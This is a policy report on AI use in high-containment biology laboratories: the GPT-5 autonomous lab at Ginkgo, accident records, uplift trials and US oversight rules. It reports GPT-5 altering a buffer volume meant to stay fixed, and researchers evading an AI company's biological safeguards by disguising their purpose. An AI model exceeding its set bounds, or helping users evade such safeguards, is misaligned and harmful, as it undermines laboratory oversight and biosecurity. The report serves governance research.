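# Governing AI in high-containment biological laboratories, and when to regulate

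## High-containment laboratories and the AI used in them

A high-containment laboratory is built and run for work with pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease. Staff diagnose dangerous infections, study the microbes that cause them, and develop vaccines and drugs. An international scale of four biosafety levels (BSL) ranks laboratories by the hazard of the work they can safely do. "High containment" means the top two levels, BSL-3 and BSL-4.

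Biologists use AI to monitor equipment, check records, answer research questions and propose new proteins. In a few automated laboratories, AI also chooses the next experiment for robots to run, though the best-known experiment of this kind involved no pathogen. It is harder to establish how much AI is used in high-containment laboratories than in biology as a whole.

### The four biosafety levels

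Each biosafety level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features, and builds on the level below. The standard US description is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes the manual's four levels.

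BSL-1 is for well-understood microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill. Staff work on open benches with ordinary good technique, and the room generally needs no special design. BSL-2 is for microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard. Staff are trained to handle pathogens, the laboratory restricts entry during work, and any step that might create splashes or an infectious mist takes place inside a biosafety cabinet or similar enclosure.

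BSL-3 laboratories handle agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen High-containment Laboratory Governance*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the tuberculosis bacterium and West Nile virus as examples. At this level, the building itself is part of the protection. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) lists the main engineering features: double doors and airlocks separate the laboratory from other activities, its rooms stay at lower pressure than their surroundings so that air leaks inward, and fine filters trap airborne particles.

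BSL-4 is for agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, which often kill and have few or no effective treatments. The laboratory occupies a separate building or an isolated zone, with its own air supply, exhaust and decontamination systems. Workers change clothes before they enter and shower before they leave, and everything that comes out is decontaminated. They handle the agent either in sealed cabinets with built-in gloves or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply. Of the 49 laboratories whose equipment King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) identified, 41 used suits, seven used cabinets and one used both.

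The institution chooses the biosafety level for each piece of work, in consultation with the lead scientist, after assessing the organism and the planned experiments, so the microbe alone does not determine the level. Some laboratories also improvise between levels. King's College London found 57 that describe themselves as "BSL-3+", meaning BSL-3 with extra precautions for riskier work such as research on highly pathogenic bird flu. No international guidance defines the term, and little or no research shows that the extra precautions provide enough additional safety.

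### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. In 2003, an accidental SARS infection originated in a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, the SARS virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus, and the laboratory had poorly trained personnel, poor records and malfunctioning equipment.

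Biosecurity means preventing the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of agents, equipment and knowledge. The standard example is the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, in which someone sent the bacterium through the post as a weapon. Biosafety and biosecurity share many tools, since a good inventory reveals both mislaid and stolen vials, but biosafety addresses the risk from tired or untrained workers, while biosecurity addresses the risk from capable people who intend harm. In the US, the Congressional Research Service classes the CDC manual as a biosafety measure, while the Federal Select Agent Program covers biosecurity as well. That programme regulates the possession, use and transfer of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government lists as severe threats, and requires background investigations of the people who handle them.

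Some research poses a security problem even when every vial is accounted for, because the results could help someone cause harm. Research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use. For example, scientists have reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, and their findings could also interest someone who wanted to start a pandemic. SIPRI reports that a 2024 review found no national guidance on dual-use research in 131 of 143 countries with BSL-3 laboratories, though some may have internal measures that are not public.

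### How many laboratories there are

Based on 2024 data, SIPRI reports 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and about 3,500 BSL-3 laboratories worldwide. Both figures come from a mapping study by Muluneh and colleagues, and they are estimates because no comprehensive register exists. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes the lack of such a register for BSL-3 laboratories.

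SIPRI compares the figure of 110 BSL-4 laboratories with 69 in 2023 and 13 in 2000, but some of the increase from 69 to 110 may come from differences in how laboratories were counted. The 69 counted by King's College London included 51 in operation, three under construction and 15 planned. The King's team also had to choose a definition of maximum containment because countries do not share one. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a World Health Organization figure of only 43. They also found conflicting counts for the United States in 2008, with 12 BSL-4 laboratories in one source and five in a government audit. There is little doubt that the number of laboratories has grown, but these counts are too inconsistent to give a reliable growth rate.

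BSL-3 counts depend even more on method. The mapping study places 47% of the world's BSL-3 laboratories in the United States, which works out to roughly 1,650, but the Congressional Research Service reports only 187 US entities with BSL-3 laboratories on the select agent register in 2022. Both figures can be right, since one university may run several laboratories and those without select agents need not register. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* reports that a search of scientific publications found BSL-3 laboratories in 57 countries, compared with 149 in the mapping study. Such a search would miss a laboratory that does diagnostic work and publishes nothing.

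Only 27% of BSL-3 laboratories had any public information on their location or on the pathogens they study. Because so little is public, the lack of a published case of a particular AI use in high containment is weak evidence that the use is not happening.

### Five uses of AI

In high-containment laboratories, AI is most clearly established in monitoring the facility and its staff. Containment depends on pressure, filters, doors and protective clothing all working at once, and software can track many such signals continuously. SIPRI describes AI as increasingly common in routine monitoring and in tracking equipment performance. It names no laboratory, but one documented example is a monitoring system for a BSL-3 laboratory in Taiwan, discussed in the section on limits and records.

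Many laboratories keep their inventories and experiment logs in a laboratory information-management system, a database that records who handled what and when. AI can also search those logs for odd patterns, such as a user who opens files at unusual times or a sample count that does not match the freezer, and flag a possible mistake or insider threat. SIPRI cites commercial products from the software companies Benchling and Scispot, but the documented use is in ordinary laboratories. SIPRI treats use in high-containment laboratories as a prospect and observes that many of them still rely on internal databases or a mixture of paper and digital files.

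Researchers also use language models, the systems behind chatbots, for advice. The models summarise papers, suggest explanations and propose experiments, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, describe Google's AI co-scientist, which proposed new uses for existing drugs that collaborating laboratories then confirmed in test-tube experiments. People chose the problems and carried out the physical work. There is also evidence that people consult models about more sensitive biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) recounts a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic described people getting round its models' biological safeguards. Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm.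 The briefing does not give the containment level at which they worked, so it does not show that models are used this way in high-containment laboratories. An institution could easily miss such use, because a researcher can consult a chatbot at her desk and apply the advice from memory in the laboratory.

Biological design tools are AI models, trained on biological data, that predict or propose sequences, structures or functions. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a "virtual laboratory" of AI agents that designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. People made the nanobodies, and tests showed that they bound to variants of their target. Binding tests can use purified viral protein, so this example does not show that the tools are used in high-containment laboratories.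 The design work happens on a computer, and containment becomes relevant when someone builds the design. The Congressional Research Service points out that until then, nobody knows whether the design works or what risks it carries.

An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software or equipment, rather than only giving advice. In a self-driving laboratory, an agent connected to robots picks each experiment and the robots perform it, with little or no human action between rounds. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, runs a robotic laboratory that can work this way. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* describes a reporter's visit there, which found projects on fertiliser microbes, proteins that make snow or ice, and pharmaceuticals. The documented experience with agents that direct robots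 comes from ordinary biotechnology of this kind.

### GPT-5 and the Ginkgo laboratory

The best-known case connected Ginkgo's robots to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The task was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which works without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria (here *E. coli*), keep the protein-making machinery, and add DNA instructions and a mixture of chemicals. The test product was a fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because a sample's brightness shows how much protein it contains. The experiment involved no pathogen, so it provides no direct evidence about whether an agent could work safely with one.

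Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop in which GPT-5 proposed recipes for plates with 384 small wells. A validation program rejected any plate design that broke fixed rules on layout, controls, permitted ingredients or volumes. Other software turned the accepted designs into instructions for robots, which mixed the reactions, incubated them and measured their glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notebook entries on the findings and designed the next round.

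Six rounds of testing over six months covered 29,527 different mixtures, and further testing brought the total to about 36,000. The cheapest recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best earlier result of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27%.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, when performance jumped, the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that held the previous record. At about the same time, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA template and the bacterial extract. The researchers credit all these changes together, and the study's design cannot separate their effects. They also took the $698 benchmark from the earlier team's published figures. NPR noted in June that the paper had not been peer reviewed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that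 the result covers one protein and one reaction system. When the researchers tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, they could detect nine of them.

The division of labour matters more for oversight than the price does. Ginkgo's employees wrote every robot procedure, prepared and loaded the materials, and fixed problems with the stock solutions. GPT-5 could vary the recipe only within bounds that people had set. Even so, two of its 480 plates turned out to have basic flaws after they had run. In one, the model had made room for other ingredients by changing a buffer volume that was supposed to stay fixed, and the wells received more liquid than the design allowed. The other flaw was a unit conversion error. Two bad plates in 480 is a good record, and these wasted little more than some reagents. But the buffer error got through because nobody had thought to write a rule against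 it into the validation program. The team then added one, but any laboratory that adopted the method would still be exposed to errors that nobody had anticipated.

### What existing rules take for granted

The rules for high containment assume that a trained person carries out a procedure that others have approved beforehand. The CDC's advisory manual calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" its core principle, and an institution must know which experiments it plans to run before it can choose a biosafety level. Training is also designed for people. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* recommends theory, hands-on practice and then mentored work on the job. Xia, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China*, describe a similar effort to produce certified users for China's first BSL-4 laboratory.

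An AI that monitors air pressure does not affect the assumption that reviewers see experiments before they are run. An AI that advises researchers weakens it slightly, since the person at the bench may be following a suggestion that no reviewer saw. The assumption fails in the Ginkgo arrangement, where people approved the robot procedures and the permitted ingredients, and a program then accepted or rejected each plate that GPT-5 proposed. A committee reviewing such a project in advance would see the limits on the experiments but not a list of them.

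## How AI changes the risk of accidents and misuse

When AI designs experiments and robots run them, a laboratory can carry out more procedures than its staff could by hand, and each extra procedure is another chance for something to go wrong. However, a robot cannot catch an infection from a needle, and software may detect a fault before a person does. AI can also aid deliberate harm by helping an outsider break into a laboratory's computers or helping a scientist do unapproved work. Whether total risk rises or falls depends on the size of these effects, and researchers have measured very few of them.

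### The accident record

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) covers public reports of people infected through laboratory work and of pathogens that escaped by accident. It includes 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes.

Most of the infections came from fairly ordinary microbes. One type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, including 109 in a single US outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. About 81% of the infections involved pathogens in risk group 2, the moderate-hazard group that laboratories usually handle at BSL-2. But 12 of the 16 escapes involved risk group 3, which includes the SARS virus. After the Singapore infection of 2003, that virus also escaped from laboratories in Taiwan and Beijing, and the three escapes led to 13 known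 cases. Garbuglia and colleagues class the Taiwanese laboratory as BSL-4 and the Beijing one as BSL-3.

A single escape accounts for most of the recorded harm. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria, reportedly because it had used expired disinfectant, and infected 10,528 people. That is more than thirty times the number of laboratory infections in the whole review. Most of the other escapes infected few people or none, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of harm.

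The true number of incidents is also unknown. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) notes that many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents. Blacksell and colleagues could count only incidents that had been made public, and they warn that their total may be "the tip of the iceberg". The United States accounts for 238 of their 309 infections, probably more because of differences in publication than because its laboratories are more careless. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) later found 712 human cases between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many. The three additional years it covers may explain part of the increase, but the difference is too large to treat either figure as the true total. Neither review gives a rate, which would require knowing how many procedures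 the world's laboratories carried out.

Infection records also leave out nearly all containment failures in which nobody fell ill. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the CDC received 639 reports of releases from US laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 described an infection, and none of those infections caused a death or spread to another person.

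### Which accidents AI could prevent

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections to procedural errors, a broad category that includes poor technique, inadequate training and the wrong protective equipment. They attribute another 7% to needlestick injuries. Of the 16 escapes, ten followed procedural errors and five have no stated cause. Only one followed an engineering failure, in which contaminated wastewater leaked from old drains at Pirbright in England and foot-and-mouth disease reached nearby farms.

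Equipment monitoring, the best-established use of AI in high containment, addresses the rarest of the recorded causes, which may be rare partly because ordinary alarms already work well. Software that checks stock and records might prevent more accidents. At Lanzhou, it could have flagged the expired disinfectant. In 2014, staff moving laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage, and a complete inventory would have listed them. Nobody has tested whether AI prevents failures like these, and the percentages are uncertain because, as Dhawan and colleagues conclude, most causes are unknown or under-reported.

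Robots could remove people from some dangerous steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes BioMARS, a two-armed robot directed by AI agents that grows cells, detects errors in its own procedure and gets results comparable to those of manual work. Growing cells is routine laboratory work, so BioMARS shows that a machine can do delicate handling but not that it makes work with a pathogen safer. Someone must also clear the jam when a robot drops a plate, and that person may have had less practice at the bench than earlier staff.

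It is hard to say how much practice protects people. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine infections and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens. Experience does not prevent all mistakes. But experienced staff may also do more of the hazardous work, in which case they would appear often in the record even if practice made each procedure safer.

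### More experiments and fewer errors per experiment

Policy on AI and biology has focused on people who might use AI to make a weapon. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, argues in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that accidents deserve more attention. Accidents already cause documented harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. GovAI expects AI to let more people attempt more ambitious biology, which could raise the total number of accidents even if each person is no more careless than before. Some would be what it calls "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the edge of the safety rules or outside them.

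GovAI accepts that accidents are usually less severe than deliberate attacks, and it presents biosafety as a foundation for measures against misuse, not a replacement for them. Its case is strongest for precautions that help prevent both accidents and misuse, such as a good inventory. The grey zone matters less for high-containment laboratories, which are expensive and usually supervised. GovAI's argument about volume is more pressing for them.

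AI can make each laboratory procedure safer and still lead to more incidents if it increases the number of procedures enough. Suppose a laboratory carries out 1,000 procedures a year and has two incidents, a rate of 0.2%. It then adopts AI and robots, which triple the number of procedures and cut the incident rate by 40%, to 0.12%. The laboratory now has 3.6 incidents a year, 80% more than before. These figures are invented. In general, if AI multiplies the number of procedures by *k* and cuts the incident rate by a fraction *c*, the number of incidents changes by a factor of *k* × (1 − *c*). The number of incidents stays the same when *c* equals 1 − 1/*k*, so the rate has to fall by two-thirds if there are three times as many procedures, and by 90% if there are ten times as many.

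The laboratory also produces three times as much research, so the risk per result has fallen by 40%. That is a good argument for automation if the additional experiments are worth doing. But the staff and the people who live nearby face the total risk, however much research the laboratory produces.

The laboratory would also find it hard to tell that anything had changed. If incidents happen independently, a laboratory that averages two incidents a year will record four or more in about one year in seven by chance. A laboratory whose true average has risen to 3.6 will record two or fewer in about three years in ten. A manager who judged the new system by its first year of incidents could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Near misses are more informative because there are more of them, provided staff report them as consistently as before.

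The example also treats every incident as equally bad, but the Lanzhou escape shows that some are far worse than others. Automation could make the average incident milder, because a spill inside a sealed robot may expose nobody. But a robot given a faulty instruction will repeat it in every sample until someone notices, so a single mistake could have larger effects.

By speeding up work on vaccines and drugs, AI could also greatly reduce the harm from an outbreak that follows an accident, though it would not prevent the accident and would come too late for the first people infected. Chan and colleagues report that during the COVID-19 pandemic researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to develop vaccines and treatments faster. Harvard's Belfer Center lists more efficient design of mRNA, the genetic material in some vaccines, among the likely benefits.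 The size of the benefit depends on how much of the wait for a vaccine is spent on design rather than on clinical trials and manufacturing.

### What trials with novices have found

AI could also change who can do difficult laboratory work. Researchers call the improvement a person gets from AI "uplift". Most studies of uplift have recruited novices, because policymakers worry that AI might replace the training that has so far limited dangerous biology to specialists.

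*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which found that language models had little effect on novices' performance. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a BSL-2 laboratory on tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

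With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis devised after the trial, and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both AI hindering novices and AI more than doubling their success rate. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps even when they did not finish, which is some sign of real help.

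The models also gave novices in the trial bad advice. In the task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, they came to think less of the models' help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

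The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written questions and programming problems in biology. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert results, though this is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

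Zhang and colleagues also recorded how sure people were of their answers. Participants who said they were completely certain scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it, so AI did not create the overconfidence. But AI did make people more confident overall, and in a laboratory a confident mistake can lead straight to an unsafe action. Deferring to the model was usually a good strategy in the tests, where models working alone often outscored the people using them. The same habit could be dangerous in a laboratory, where the harm from a single wrong answer may outweigh the benefit of many correct ones.

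Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise poor answers. They expect AI to help specialists mostly by speeding up their work and helping with troubleshooting. They cite a test of practical virology problems on which the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. A virologist who knows these scores has good reason to take the model's advice seriously, even though it got more than half of the questions wrong.

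### The people nobody has tested

Both trials studied novices rather than people who work in high-containment laboratories. Hong and colleagues tested them in a BSL-2 laboratory, and Zhang and colleagues tested them at computers. Both teams measured whether participants succeeded at tasks, which is little evidence of whether they worked safely. No trial has yet measured how trained staff in high containment perform with current models, or whether they have more or fewer accidents when using them.

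Both teams also used older AI systems, from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In September 2026, the US radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic had said its 2025 models were well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about today's models. The trials therefore cannot set an upper limit on what AI now adds, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case.

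The evidence on trained scientists consists of opinions rather than measurements. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, analysed interviews with 20 researchers. Nearly all were academic virologists at US institutions, and one directed a BSL-3 laboratory. The interviewees valued AI for analysing data, writing code and summarising papers, but worried that it would give them wrong information, which several had seen it do. A few feared that the next generation would rely on AI, understand less of the underlying science and be worse at working out why an experiment had failed. In high containment, weaker understanding would also be a safety problem, because staff have to recognise when something is going wrong.

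Many of the virologists doubted that AI could design a more dangerous pathogen, since scientists cannot routinely do so themselves. Most of those asked said they would want experimental evidence before believing that a model could do this. Their scepticism deserves weight because they know how often a promising design fails in practice. But the interviews took place between May and July 2024, and most of the people Walsh and Gronvall contacted did not reply. Several of those who did said they expected to change their minds as the technology developed.

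### Insiders, intruders and agents

Some of the evidence on misuse involves trained scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases by the count in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists evaded controls that block users in certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. One wanted help with a grant application for experiments on a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do.

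These cases show that some professional researchers will evade an AI company's safeguards, so those safeguards cannot reliably replace oversight by the laboratory. The cases do not establish that anyone planned a weapon, since a scientist in a blocked region might hide her location just to use the product. Anthropic chose the cases as its most notable, so they do not show how common such behaviour is, and outsiders cannot check its account of them.

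AI companies will probably continue to have difficulty judging intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that capable people who want to do harm can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. An AI company sees a scientist's questions but usually cannot know which project her institution approved, and the institution may never see the questions. A mismatch between the questions and the approved project would be a useful warning, but at present neither side can easily notice one.

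Insiders at high-containment laboratories pose a particular problem because they already have training and authorised access. Chan and colleagues note that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards built into a model less effective. AI could still give insiders something they lack, most obviously expertise outside their own field. Staff vetting and control of materials therefore remain important even if AI companies screen their users well.

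AI may also make it easier for outsiders to break into a laboratory's computer systems. Anthropic reports that individuals using AI now carry out intrusions that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, intruders breached a software supplier and then took data from about 200 of its customers. In another, intruders claimed they could control the current in home electric-car chargers. These were attacks on ordinary businesses, but a laboratory has the same weaknesses if it keeps its inventory records with an outside supplier or connects its equipment to the internet. An intruder could learn what the laboratory holds, alter its records or interfere with its alarms. Locked freezers and doors that work without a network would limit the damage.

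AI agents did much of the work in these intrusions, but people chose the targets. An agent can also go beyond what its operators intended when no attacker is involved, as GPT-5 did with the buffer volume at Ginkgo. With a dangerous pathogen, the consequences of a similar mistake would depend on what the agent could control. An agent that runs pumps, incubators or airflow can carry out its own mistake, while one that can only propose experiments needs a person or another program to do so.

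## Deciding which uses of AI need oversight

A laboratory has to choose which uses of AI get full review, because reviewing every use would take up most of its reviewers' time with trivial cases, and reviewing none could miss an agent that was choosing experiments with a dangerous virus. The five common criteria are the pathogen, the possible outcome of the research, what the AI tool can do, the data used to train it, and how much it may do without human involvement. Each catches some risks and misses others, so a workable scheme has to combine them.

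### By pathogen

US law regulates select agents by name, so laboratory staff can usually tell quickly whether they hold one. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) accept that lists make rules easy to follow and help control access to whole organisms, for example through export controls. But they argue that lists are a poor way to judge new research, because biologists increasingly use parts of one organism to give new traits to another, and a list of whole organisms cannot anticipate the result. A list can also make people less alert to dangers that are not on it.

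AI widens this gap because it can be used to design organisms that have never existed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has proposed a partial remedy. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), open until 19 October, contains a draft biosafety policy that defines a novel agent as one that does not exist in nature and was deliberately designed. The policy's examples include organisms made by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". If the CDC's manual has no risk group or minimum containment level for a novel agent, NIH would have to set a level before the institution's biosafety committee could approve the work.

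Whether the draft rule applies depends on the organism, so it would not cover a scientist who used a chatbot to plan work on a familiar bacterium. It would also bind only institutions that receive NIH money.

### By outcome

The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition covers research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

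1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (theoretical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules);
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of immunisation against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. increasing its stability, transmissibility or ability to spread;
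5. altering the species or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Without this condition, the definition would be far too broad. For example, "altering" the species a virus can infect would include weakening the virus so that it no longer infected people.

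The policy has a second category for research that could lead to one of these outcomes and to serious harm. Agencies may fund such work only after an independent body has reviewed it. An outcome counts if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Competent virologists could easily disagree about which outcomes meet this threshold.

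For work done only on a computer, the policy does not prohibit a scientist from building a biological model or using one to design a new agent, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". That term covers research in countries on a government list, and research outside the United States by listed institutions or people. But if a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent, and that agent would meet either definition, the policy applies as it would to an agent designed by a person. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

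This division makes sense when design and construction are separate steps. It leaves a gap when one group publishes a design and another, without federal funding, builds it. It also fits self-driving laboratories poorly, because a project like Ginkgo's that used a pathogen would include a plan to make whatever the AI agent designed. The policy could therefore apply from the start, before any designs existed.

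The July policy replaced a 2024 policy that had two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, and Category 2, which had the higher priority, was research that could increase a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues note that Category 2 applied whichever pathogen the researchers started with, so the US Government overstates the difference when it describes the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The larger change is that the new policy bars federal money for the most dangerous work, whereas the 2024 policy mainly required oversight. The new policy may be weaker on computer-only research. The White House science office had recommended oversight of computational models that could help design dangerous agents, but the July policy commits the government only to monitoring the field.

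### By capability

Pannu and colleagues recommend assessing what an AI model can do, giving priority to capabilities that could help someone create a biological agent able to cause a pandemic. Such an assessment can reveal a danger before anyone has chosen a pathogen or written a proposal. Developers can test a model before they release it, but most laboratories lack the expertise to do this and have to rely on others' assessments.

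The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced one such assessment, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) outlines the method. The team found more than 1,100 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to experiment design and automation, and selected 57 of the most advanced for closer study. It then assessed each one's maturity, availability and capabilities for misuse, and combined these into one score.

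RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "red" (high concern) and 15 "amber" (needing case-by-case assessment). The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools classed as potentially dangerous (61.5%) were fully open source. That share partly reflects the scoring, which counted availability and so made open tools more likely to be placed in this class. It is more informative that the index showed no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and its accessibility. With only 57 tools, the analysis could have missed a weak relationship, but there is no sign that developers restrict the more dangerous tools more tightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. A laboratory therefore cannot treat a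 tool's public availability as evidence that it is safe.

Regulators have tried using computing power as a simpler measure of capability. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that computing power may not identify dangerous biological tools, although it is a good guide to the abilities of chatbots. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein-design model, should be placed in the strictest class of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

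A committee that judges tools one at a time can also miss what they can do together. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 general language models could operate specialist protein-design tools. They divided a computer-based design project into eight steps and gave each model ten attempts at each step. Seven models refused every task. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed every step perfectly at least once. Multiplying its success rates gives about a 3% chance of completing all eight steps in a row, even with correct answers supplied from earlier steps. These models were far from reliable, and newer ones have since appeared. But a committee that assessed only the design tool would overlook the chatbot that lets an inexperienced person use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that agents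 may help users recreate abilities that developers deliberately removed.

### By training data

A biological model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) cite the models ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain viral data out of training. Both then did worse on tasks involving viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it recovered some of that ability. Leaving data out of a model therefore offers limited protection if other people can obtain the data and train the model on it.

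Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose to control the data itself, through five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). These do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | None required; monitoring is optional |
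| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour, a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | People with accredited identities | As above, plus physical security keys, hidden marks that trace leaks, and alerts shared between institutions |
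| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist medical treatment | People with approval for a specific use | As above, plus a secure research environment, decoy data and checks on how each user types and moves the cursor |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | People who pass screening in advance | As above, plus facial recognition and a full record of the data's origin |

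In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. At the top levels, this could mean that a model trained on the data never leaves the environment.

Unlike the other approaches, data levels cover laboratories that use no AI but produce data that could later train a dangerous tool elsewhere. Under the proposal, a BSL-3 laboratory that measures how viral variants escape antibodies would have to classify the data before collecting it.

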